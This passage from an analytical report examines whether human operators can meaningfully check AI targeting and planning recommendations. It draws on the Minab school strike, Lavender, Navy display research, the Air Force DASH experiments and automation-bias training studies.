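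Lack of time can turn an approval rule into a veto rule in all but name. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and the operators have time to check only 400. On those they accept 95% of the right ones and reject 60% of the wrong ones. The outcome depends on what happens to the other 600:

| Rule | Real targets struck | Wrong targets struck | Left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
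| Approval, unchecked targets wait | 342 | 16 | 600 |
| Veto, unchecked targets go ahead | 882 | 76 | 0 |
| Approval, operators accept unchecked targets | 882 | 76 | 0 |

The bottom two rows are identical, even though a person clicked "accept" on every strike in the last one. A veto rule can still be right for missile defence, where a delay may let a missile sink the ship. But the rule requires a machine that is very rarely wrong, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

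### Targets per hour

How many targets people can check depends on four numbers. If *n* reviewers are on duty and spend a share *u* of their time on checks, *h* targets arrive per hour, and each needs *m* minutes, then

share of targets they can check = 60 × *n* × *u* / (*h* × *m*)

up to a maximum of 100%. The next table uses the 70% limit from the missile experiment for *u*. The first two rows follow the war with Iran in 2026, in which, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The third is the daily capacity that the Pentagon's Maven program gives for itself. The last is a rate of recommendations that the head of the US geospatial intelligence agency gave in March 2026, as relayed by SoylentNews.

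| Tempo | Targets per hour | Reviewers on duty for a ten-minute check | Time per target with ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 in 38 days | 14 | 4 | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 42 | 10 | 10 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | 208 | 50 | 2 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 1,000 | 239 | 25 seconds |

Reviewers in the last row have less time than people in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* took to decide when shown a recommendation. A good display can shorten a check by putting the image, its date and any conflicting reports in one place, but it can't shorten the half hour a drone needs to fly back for another look. If the check that would expose the error takes longer than the time available, the operator can't make it, however good the display is.

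Forced reflection seems to add little time by comparison. An extra 20 seconds per decision comes to about 5.5 working hours for 1,000 targets. That is 3% of the time ten reviewers have if the targets are spread over a day, but more than three quarters of it at 1,000 targets an hour.

These are averages, and targets arrive in bursts. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, more than double the tempo of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. If staffing didn't grow to match, each target got less attention. But the public figures don't show how rushed the reviewers were, because the number of reviewers is not public, a strike can rest on months of earlier work, and many recommendations never become strikes.

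### "Humans make decisions"

In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's answer to senators who asked about AI in targeting: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." The argument behind this reply is that human judgement was exercised because a person with the authority to refuse approved each strike, and nobody approves a strike without judging the target.

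An approval is evidence of judgement about the target only if the operator would have been less likely to give it had the target been wrong. If a machine is right nine times in ten, and its operator approves 95% of its right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones, the odds that an approved target is right rise from 9 to 1 to about 21 to 1. If she approves 98% of both, the odds stay at 9 to 1, and her approval is no evidence that the target is right. A reviewer can't distinguish these two cases from a log entry that records only the click.

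Approval does settle who is accountable. Lyngaas reports that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI in making them. A commander is thus responsible for a strike whether or not anybody looked at the target carefully. Hegseth's reply explains well who is accountable, but it is poor evidence that anyone checked the target.

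The dispute over Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza depends on the same distinction. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that intelligence officers typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The anonymous officers said the army had approved wide use of the system after a sample check found it about 90% accurate. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

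If the officers' account is right, the check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man wrongly marked as a fighter, so approval did almost nothing to prevent the error that mattered most. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists a false-positive rate of 10 to 20% in a summary table, but no published test supports that range or the 90%. A short final review is also ambiguous evidence, because twenty seconds may be enough to sign off a file that three analysts have spent a day on but is far too little for one that nobody has opened.

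If commanders instead chose which confidence levels to accept, as Kahn and colleagues think, they still exercised human judgement, but about an acceptable rate of error. A commander can accept one wrong target in ten without anyone deciding that a particular man is a fighter. To find out which kind of judgement was made, an investigator would need to know what each approver opened, for how long, and how often they refused. Such records may not exist. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the Pentagon said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024.

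### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Other counts differ somewhat.

The age of the data is the best-established part of the explanation. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites March reports of a preliminary US finding that the United States was responsible for an attack based on outdated targeting data. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report relayed by Middle East Eye.

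Most other details come from officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry to Bloomberg. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* relays the chronology. By 2017, satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound. Images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. In 2019 a US analyst recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting that database.

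The evidence on AI is thinner. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school. There is also no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Maven's maker, Palantir, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its flaws, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault.

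If the officials are right, staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound, when the software apparently did not check this. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the matter said in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* that the function had already found some anomalies.

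The same article describes other causes. With Maven's help, staff did in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess danger to civilians, and none of their members reviewed the site. The order for an overwhelming first assault also left less time to finalise targets.

Staff without AI would quite possibly have made the same mistake. The record had been wrong for years, and earlier reviews at a peacetime pace had not corrected it. In 1999, with no AI involved, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after US databases failed to show where the embassy was. AI may still have made the mistake in this case more likely by speeding up the work and giving people a reason to think someone or something else had checked. Only the full inquiry could show how much each factor contributed, for example by setting out who opened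 the file and which images they saw.

In October, Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report at least until after the November elections, while a spokesman said the investigation was continuing. Amnesty International UK had asked investigators to establish how the military might have used AI at each step. In September, three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to examine the case. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish the AI failures they cited. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. That finding concerns the attack as a whole, whether or not software played a part.

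### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon. The commission also entered Abraham's article on Lavender into the record.

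Officers have made the opposing case. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says AI has cut work from hours or days to seconds, while people still make the final decision. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, credits AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Conley's is a strong example of speed saving lives, but it concerns warnings, where errors usually do less harm than in targeting. A pilot who turns away from a missile battery that isn't there loses some fuel and time, while a strike on a false target can kill a family.

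Speed can also make a strike more accurate. If the vehicle under the trees may drive off, a decision based on a two-minute-old image is safer than one based on a 40-minute-old image. Faster processing offered no such benefit at Minab, because a school does not move.

Faster software might also free time for hard cases. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that people used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems that Maven has replaced. Removing that work doesn't reduce the judgement people exercise. Ten reviewers facing 1,000 targets a day have about ten minutes for each. If 800 of the targets are simple enough for a two-minute check, the reviewers can spend 42 minutes on each of the other 200.

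The calculation holds only if commanders use the saved minutes for checking rather than for more targets, and if someone can tell which cases are hard. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who describes the benefits of speed for The Washington Institute, also insists that analysts must know when to question a recommendation. The Minab site would probably have gone into the two-minute pile, since it was a fixed location that the main database had listed as military for years. A sorting rule that flagged only doubtful scores would have missed it, but if the rule had also sent every target with an old record for a slow check, someone might have had time to notice the play markings.

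## Experiments with serving military crews

Students and online volunteers supplied much of the evidence on explanations and timing. Serving crews bring trained habits and expertise to a test, but few are available, and the organisers often have a stake in the system being tested. The US Navy mostly measured how well its officers understood the situation, while the US Air Force has mostly published figures on speed and output.

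### A display built from crews' mistakes

After the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988, the Navy started a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. The researchers first studied how a ship's captain and tactical action officer make decisions when directing its air defence together. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that 87% of the information these officers handled when assessing a situation served to match the situation with something they had met before. In another 12% of cases, they built a story to explain the evidence. They chose their response almost entirely by recognising which standard tactic applied.

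The researchers then watched experienced crews work through simulated missions with many aircraft and ambiguous evidence. Officers mixed up similar track numbers, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and linked earlier events to the wrong aircraft. Some kept their first impression of a threat whatever happened next. These mistakes resemble those on the *Vincennes*, so its crew was probably not unusual. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison add in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that most of the recorded errors were omissions, such as failing to take a defensive measure.

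The team designed parts of a new display to prevent particular mistakes:

| Mistake | Part of the display |
|---|---|
| Misremembering what an aircraft has done | A plot of its altitude and distance over time |
| Forgetting a required action | A chart of planned actions, showing when each is useful and which the crew has taken |
| Clinging to a first impression | A list of evidence for and against the current assessment, with the assumptions it requires |
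| Overlooking an important aircraft | A list of aircraft in order of priority |

For example, the evidence list might show that calling an aircraft a threat means assuming it carries a weapon. The captain could then send a friendly aircraft to check. Officers could also call up the raw data, which earlier users had wanted to see before deciding to engage.

Eight expert teams tested the prototype in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, and the researchers rotated the order. At set moments, the researchers asked the teams which aircraft mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the critical aircraft early and midway through a scenario. They did no better late in a scenario, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft had become obvious by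 then. They also took significantly more of the required defensive actions in time and spent less time passing sensor data to one another by voice.

The prototype did not change how often crews warned aircraft or pointed fire-control radar at them, which can provoke an attack. So it seems to have made crews quicker to protect themselves without making them more aggressive. But the paper does not report how many wrongful engagements occurred, the kind of error that led the Navy to start the program. Officers rated the evidence list highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, which is encouraging but only their opinion. The paper also describes no scenario in which the software's threat assessment was deliberately wrong, so it gives no value for *r*, the share of wrong outputs that operators reject.

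The test also showed that designers can misjudge what crews will use. One part of the prototype used coloured squares to compare each aircraft with typical threats. Although officers rely heavily on matching, they disliked this part and did not use it as intended, and the designers dropped it. The team lacked the resources to test each part separately, so nobody knows how much the evidence list contributed to the results. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998), in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, acknowledged that significant work remained on designing such systems and training their users.

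### Lists of options and dimmed symbols

The chart of planned actions also raised the question of whether listing possible responses influences which one an officer chooses. In *The Impact of a Response Management Tool*, St. John (1998) showed 16 Navy officers printed screens of aircraft near their ship and gave them 15 seconds to respond to each. Some screens listed every standard response, from monitoring an aircraft to engaging it. Others listed only those suited to the type of aircraft. For a probable airliner or civilian helicopter, these were five mild, defensive steps.

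The officers knew they could order actions that were not on the list. They still gave milder orders for probable civilian aircraft when they saw the short list, and those who had served as captains or tactical action officers were influenced as much as the rest. Their ratings of the aircraft's threat did not change, so the list apparently affected which actions they considered rather than what they believed about the aircraft. The list made no significant difference to orders for probable enemy aircraft, although it had in an earlier experiment.

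A targeting screen that offers only a choice of weapons could therefore make an operator more willing to strike but no more certain of the target. The screen should include "reject", "wait" and "get another image" in the same list as the weapons. Testers would miss this effect if they only asked operators to identify the vehicle, so they also need to record what the operators order.

Colour may not be enough to steer people towards the right part of a long list. St. John tested a list that showed all the responses and coloured the recommended ones, and the officers' orders were similar to those they gave with the plain full list.

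Changing how prominently symbols appeared worked better on a crowded map. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005), 27 experienced Navy users watched a simulated airspace while software dimmed the symbols of the aircraft it rated least threatening. Their responses to threatening aircraft were 25% more timely than with an undimmed display. They spot-checked the software's choices, and the dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be threats. A vision system could likewise draw faint outlines around vehicles that score just below its threshold, so that operators can check them.

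### Thousands of plans

The Air Force's experiments concern plans rather than aircraft symbols. In a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, software companies and military coders spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building planning tools, which serving crews then try out. The Air Force held three in 2025:

| Experiment | Task | Main published results |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | Handle a combat scenario, including strikes and refuelling | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
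| DASH-2, July | Choose the best weapon for each target | 30 times as many recommendations as people alone |
| DASH-3, September | Plan a full course of action | Plans up to 90% faster, with 97% valid for the best tool, against 19 minutes and 48% for people |

In DASH-1, US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. By the second run they had practised the task and worked together for longer, so experience may explain some of the sevenfold gain in speed. Practice alone is unlikely to explain all of it, but rotating the order, as the Navy did, would have shown how much it mattered. The Air Force said the machines made about as many errors as people.

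The tools tested in DASH-2 produced too many solutions for an operator to review quickly. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). An operator who looked at each of those 300 for ten seconds would need 50 minutes, while unaided staff needed about 16 minutes to write three plans.

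Some of the machines' plans were bad. Major General Robert Claude, who helps to lead the program, gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. An operator could easily miss such a fault because the rest of the plan may be sound. Claude blamed the two-week deadline for the faults. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him as saying that a person must check plans "for the foreseeable future". According to the Air Force's official account, the tools were about as accurate as people, and in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

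A surplus of plans can still help, because rejecting a good one costs little. An operator who wrongly rejects a real launcher has let it go, but an operator who rejects a sound plan can take the next. If she accepts the first plan that passes her check, then

share of chosen plans that are valid = *a* × *c* / (*a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*))

where *a* is the share of the tool's plans that are valid, and *c* and *r* are the shares of valid plans she accepts and bad plans she rejects. With a 70% tool, an operator who accepts 80% of valid plans and rejects 60% of bad ones ends up with a valid plan 82% of the time, after looking at one and a half plans on average. An operator who accepts nearly everything stays at 70%. The benefit of having more plans thus depends on *r*, for which the Air Force has published no figure.

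The calculation also assumes that one plan's faults are unrelated to the next plan's. If a tool does not account for cloud, all 300 of its plans may share that fault, and choosing among them will not help. A display could instead show a few clearly different plans and list whether the tool checked factors such as fuel, range and weather for each. A line reading "weather not considered" would give the operator a reason to look at the forecast.

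### 97% against 48%

The DASH-3 figures are the most striking because the machine was both faster and more often right. They come from an official release on DVIDS, the US military's media service. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained some of their limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48% figure covers the people's plans in general. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results tends to overstate how good it is. If seven tools each produced 20 plans, and every plan had an 80% chance of being valid, the best tool would score about 91% on average through luck. Luck cannot explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but the release gives no validity figure for the other tools. A buyer may reasonably care most about the best tool,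 provided that it is also the best on new problems.

Preparation was probably a large part of the winning software's success. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of documents, including tables of how well various missiles and jammers work. The winning company had converted all the spreadsheets and text into a format its software could use. The crews had to read and remember the material, and many were overwhelmed. To some extent, the experiment compared a well-prepared database with people's memory under stress. A searchable version of the same tables might have raised the crews' 48% without any AI planner.

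The crews were also working outside their specialities. Most had trained for air operations, but they had one hour to solve problems that also involved space, cyber and naval forces. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews worked with unclassified approximations of the real data because the networks they normally use are classified. Ohlund pointed out that the scenario was meant to take people out of their comfort zone. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how an experienced crew would do on a familiar problem.

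Neither account explains who judged the plans, what made a plan "viable and tactically valid", or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. Judges who know a plan's origin may be stricter or more lenient with it. A polished format can also make a plan look more thorough than it is.

Both percentages describe plans that machines and people made separately, so they do not show how many bad plans got past a crew using a tool, which matters most for operator judgement. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and said they made her trust the system more. If she improved those drafts, the final plans may have been better than the machine's, but the release gives no figure for them. The organisers also watched for hallucinations and saw none, so the operators were not the only people checking for them.

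Weather had exposed a weakness in DASH-2 but played only a small part in DASH-3. The simulation could not fully include it, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools could now keep infrared weapons away from cloud. The planning time is also unclear. According to the release, the tools planned in under a minute, but a 90% cut from 19 minutes leaves almost two minutes, so the two figures may cover different parts of the work.

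Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a unit can carry out. He defended the results by arguing that real operations also bring stress, unfamiliar problems and too much information, and that a computer does not forget what it has read. That is a fair point, since planners in a war would not have time to become familiar with every weapon. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News that participants would have liked the tools immediately because they were already better than current methods. She also predicted that people and machines together would outperform either alone. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues found the opposite on average for decision tasks. The DASH-3 figures cannot show whether her prediction is right because they do not include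 results for people and machines working together.

The results are good evidence that software can produce plausible plans for unfamiliar problems much faster than a hurried crew can. The tools were built in two weeks in 2025, and newer ones are probably better.

### MASH

In May 2026 the Air Force connected several of these tools in an experiment called MASH, which adds "Multi" to the DASH name. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes how one tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools.

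Errors can add up along such a chain. If each tool is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three steps are right only 73% of the time. An operator who sees only the finished plan may struggle to tell which step went wrong. MASH used the same interface for every company's software, which saves crews from learning several screens but could also hide differences in reliability between the companies' tools. A display can keep the common layout and still name the tool behind each step.

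Captain Adam Sochia, a participant, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. The team had also gained a week's practice, and the developers, who sat directly behind the operators, had been adjusting the tools in response to their comments, so these operators were no longer typical users. Henley quotes Frost as saying that the number and quality of plans rose remarkably in the second week, but gives no measure of quality. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

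Another DASH followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes runs with and without the companies' tools. After each trial, software showed operators and developers measurements of the process. The account contains no accuracy figures. Ohlund said the Air Force was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but they make the choice of judges even more important, because experts may disagree about which plan is best.

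### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has developed its version of Maven through an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now takes place three times a year, according to the Department of War. Soldiers practise finding, choosing and attacking targets, first in simulations and finally with live ammunition.

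Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the US targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. If the two groups did the same work, each of the 20 did about 100 times as much. But the corps worked in exercises rather than a war, and Probasco does not list what the 2,000 people did. Some may have done checks that the exercises left out. The 20 also had outside help, as at least 21 companies contributed to Maven and some sent engineers to work beside the soldiers.

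The claim is about efficiency, and Probasco gives no rate of wrong targets for either group. Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually support 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people split those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

The exercises offer better evidence of how users can improve a system. The corps worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback from soldiers. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse because the weather had changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. Switching off an algorithm takes less effort than judging every label, and it works when the fault affects most of them. An interface can support this with a switch for each algorithm and a record of its recent results.

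This method finds the faults that users notice. Soldiers will notice a detector that misses tanks in the rain, but in an exercise they may not notice one that marks a few water tankers as launchers, especially if nobody tells them afterwards which targets were wrong. General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged the developers' progress by the efficiency of targeting, which rewards them for removing delays. Deliberately planting errors would give the developers an equally visible measure of wrongly approved targets.

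### The Navy's four obstacles

Wong, Bennett and colleagues at a Navy laboratory in San Diego explain that experiments of this kind are hard to run well. In *Addressing Challenges of Human-AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems*, they describe plans for testing two prototypes. Show & Tell is a room that responds to speech and gestures and moves information between screens. PADRE-UxS helps staff replan missions for uncrewed vehicles by identifying constraints, proposing alternatives and explaining them.

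The researchers' first obstacle is realism. A simple scenario is easy to solve, but a realistic one may involve classified information and take weeks to play out. They propose an open scenario about disaster relief, a restricted one about defending a base, and a classified one from Navy training. The second obstacle is finding participants, since suitable sailors are rarely available in large numbers. The researchers would test ideas on many students, then on Navy civilians who know the subject, and confirm the promising ideas with active-duty sailors.

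That plan is efficient, but it could discard a display that helps only experts. An evidence list, for instance, may be useless to a student who does not know what a fighter's radar signal implies. The researchers intend to run the three groups nearly in parallel, which reduces this risk if some sailors also try the designs that students did badly with.

The remaining obstacles concern measurement. A mission's best outcome depends on what the commander wants, so experts have to write separate measures for each scenario. Researchers have many surveys about teamwork but few reliable objective measures of it. Because the Navy writes the code for both prototypes, the researchers can record screens, keystrokes and conversations, and possibly eye movements.

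Secrecy and a shortage of participants both limited a recent Brazilian test. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about air combat. Its developers could not use classified documents, so they relied on a chapter of a published 1985 manual. Three fighter pilots rated 15 answers from three language models. On one question, about the advantage of flying in a pair, the average ratings were between 4 and 4.67 out of 5. Such ratings can show that pilots find the answers sensible, but not whether they would notice a wrong answer or make better decisions with the assistant's help.

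### A follow-up that measures judgement

The Air Force could measure judgement with modest changes to DASH, since it already has crews, scenarios, and runs with and without the tools. Each crew would work under three conditions in rotating order, and the testers would also score the tool on its own:

| Condition | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Crew without the planning tool, but with searchable reference tables | A fair baseline that does not depend on memory |
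| Tool alone, using its top-ranked plan | The machine's own share of valid plans |
| Crew that sees the tool's plans at once | The result for the pair |
| Crew that sketches its own plan before seeing the tool's | Whether an independent first view helps |

The crews should not have helped build the tools, and the developers should freeze the software before the measured runs. A panel without ties to the companies would agree beforehand on what makes a plan valid. Its members would then judge all the plans in the same format, without knowing which came from a machine or how long each had taken. For problems with no perfect answer, they could rank the plans and report how often they disagreed.

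Testers would plant errors in some of the tool's plans. These could be real faults from earlier experiments, such as choosing an infrared weapon under cloud, so companies could not dismiss them as artificial. Each crew would also see sound plans that looked equally doubtful. Testers could present both right and wrong advice with high and low confidence labels, as Kahn and colleagues did, to learn whether crews judge the plan itself or follow the label.

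The testers would record how long each crew takes to reach an approved plan and report bad approvals separately. Suppose 70% of a tool's plans are valid. Crew A approves 20 plans an hour and accepts 98% of the plans it sees, whether valid or not, which yields 14 valid plans and six bad ones. Crew B approves 12 an hour, accepting 80% of valid plans and rejecting 90% of bad ones, which yields about 11 valid plans and fewer than one bad one. Crew A is faster and approves more valid plans per hour, but it also approves about ten times as many bad ones.

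One two-week event would probably include too few crews to measure how often crews miss errors. The Air Force could pool results from several events if it kept the scoring rules and a common set of test plans unchanged, while the companies kept improving their tools between events.

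## Training operators to judge AI outputs

A crew that approves bad plans may lack time or a clear display, but it may also never have learned what the tool gets wrong. Knowing which button accepts a label doesn't help with that. An operator also needs to know where the system fails, what its scores mean, how to check an output and when to stop using it. For the model that watches the road with the parked vehicle, a lesson might cover the following:

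| What to learn | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the system fails | It has no category for water tankers |
| What its scores mean | On this road, a score of 0.90 means about a 16% chance of a launcher |
| How to check an output | Zoom in for a launch rail or hose fittings, then read the image's age and the source of each report |
| When to stop using it | Switch it off when the camera looks straight down, because the developers trained it on slanting views |

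### Mental models and boundary awareness

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a 2003 Patriot accident that shows how much harm a wrong mental model can do. Crews had put their launchers on standby so that the system, which was in automatic mode, could not fire before someone took a second look. When a false missile track appeared, the officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. In automatic mode a ready launcher fires, so the system launched a missile, which destroyed a US Navy F-18. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, thinks the officer either did not know this or forgot it in the rush.

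Boundary awareness is the part of an operator's mental model that covers where a system stops being reliable. The Air Force targeting program crossed such a boundary when the view changed from slanting to almost vertical, and it was right about 25% of the time. An operator who knew which images the program was trained on would have had reason to doubt its outputs, whatever its confidence score.

People often fail to discover these boundaries just by using a system. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people judged whether videos showed stalled blood vessels, with help from an AI assistant. After practice, 72% said they didn't know, or were unsure whether they knew, what types of errors the assistant made. The researchers had tuned some versions to make one type of error more often than the other, but most users of each version thought it made both equally often.

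Teaching people when to rely on an AI works better, though not for everyone. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), online workers practised on examples chosen to reveal where a model failed. About half correctly identified where it failed, and they then performed better. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues used software to find groups of cases in which people had relied on the AI when they shouldn't have, or ignored it when it was right. A language model turned each group into a rule in plain words, which people learned before starting work. The lesson raised the combined accuracy of person and AI by 5.2% on a task of spotting traffic lights in noisy images, but had no effect on multiple-choice questions.

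A rule has to be simple enough to apply under pressure. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) reviews earlier research that used rules as short as "old and high blood pressure" to mark where a model fails. A similar rule for targeting might be "partly under trees and seen from above".

### Patriot crews after 2003

After the accidents, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the Army's research on the question, found that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army had trusted the system too much, shortened operators' training and staffed crews with less experienced people.

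The training that remained consisted largely of drills. Trainers judged crews by whether they carried out a procedure correctly, and crews that succeeded qualified for the operational rota. A crew can perform such a drill perfectly without having to judge whether the track on the screen is real. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" for neglecting critical thinking.

People who watch a machine that is almost always right lose track of the situation, so better drills would not solve Vane's problem. When something goes wrong, they need time to understand it but have the least time to do so. Hawley calls sustained vigilance an unrealistic expectation and writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon.

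Even so, Hawley recommends that crews build trust in the system gradually, learning from experience when to trust it. They need long, hands-on training with difficult cases that stretch their understanding. Developers should also test prototypes with expert crews early enough to change the design. Hawley also warns against trusting the system too little, since a mass missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insists on controlling every step.

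The Army accepted that Patriot is not always right and added oversight to the decision to fire. It put incidents like those of 2003 into the training and taught operators how to query the system's identification of a track. But when Hawley wrote in January 2017, training was not much longer than before, and operators still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. The same kinds of incident kept occurring in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Crews may therefore have learned to recognise the 2003 incidents without getting much better at judging unfamiliar situations. Hawley gives no error rates, so his account cannot show how much the changes helped.

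### Practising with a machine that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether people catch more of a machine's errors if they have seen it fail in training. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when a fault occurred and diagnosed the cause. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in training.

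In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and finally gave a wrong diagnosis:

| Error in the test | Students who only heard the warning | Students who also saw misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

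The top two rows show errors of omission, and the warning alone did little to prevent the first. By the second, the untrained group had caught up with the trained group, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from their first miss.

The last row shows an error of commission, which practice with missing alarms did not reduce. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse pattern, in which wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more carefully but did not make them monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of each function. For a targeting system, those failures would include both false labels and launchers the system fails to mark. The 2008 experiment analysed only 23 people, so its percentages are rough.

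*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used a newer version of the simulation to test whether 88 students would follow an aid's wrong diagnosis (a commission error). The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of those 44 followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had previously seen only correct ones. Among the students who had seen the early failure, trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they went on checking almost everything.

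Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, five had opened all the information they needed to reject it, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A trainer who only confirms that an operator opened the second image would miss this problem, so the trainer should also ask what the image showed.

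Neither experiment measured whether trainees became too suspicious. Exposure to errors raised *r*, the share of wrong outputs that people reject, but it may also have lowered *c*, the share of right outputs that they accept.

### When feedback is missing or late

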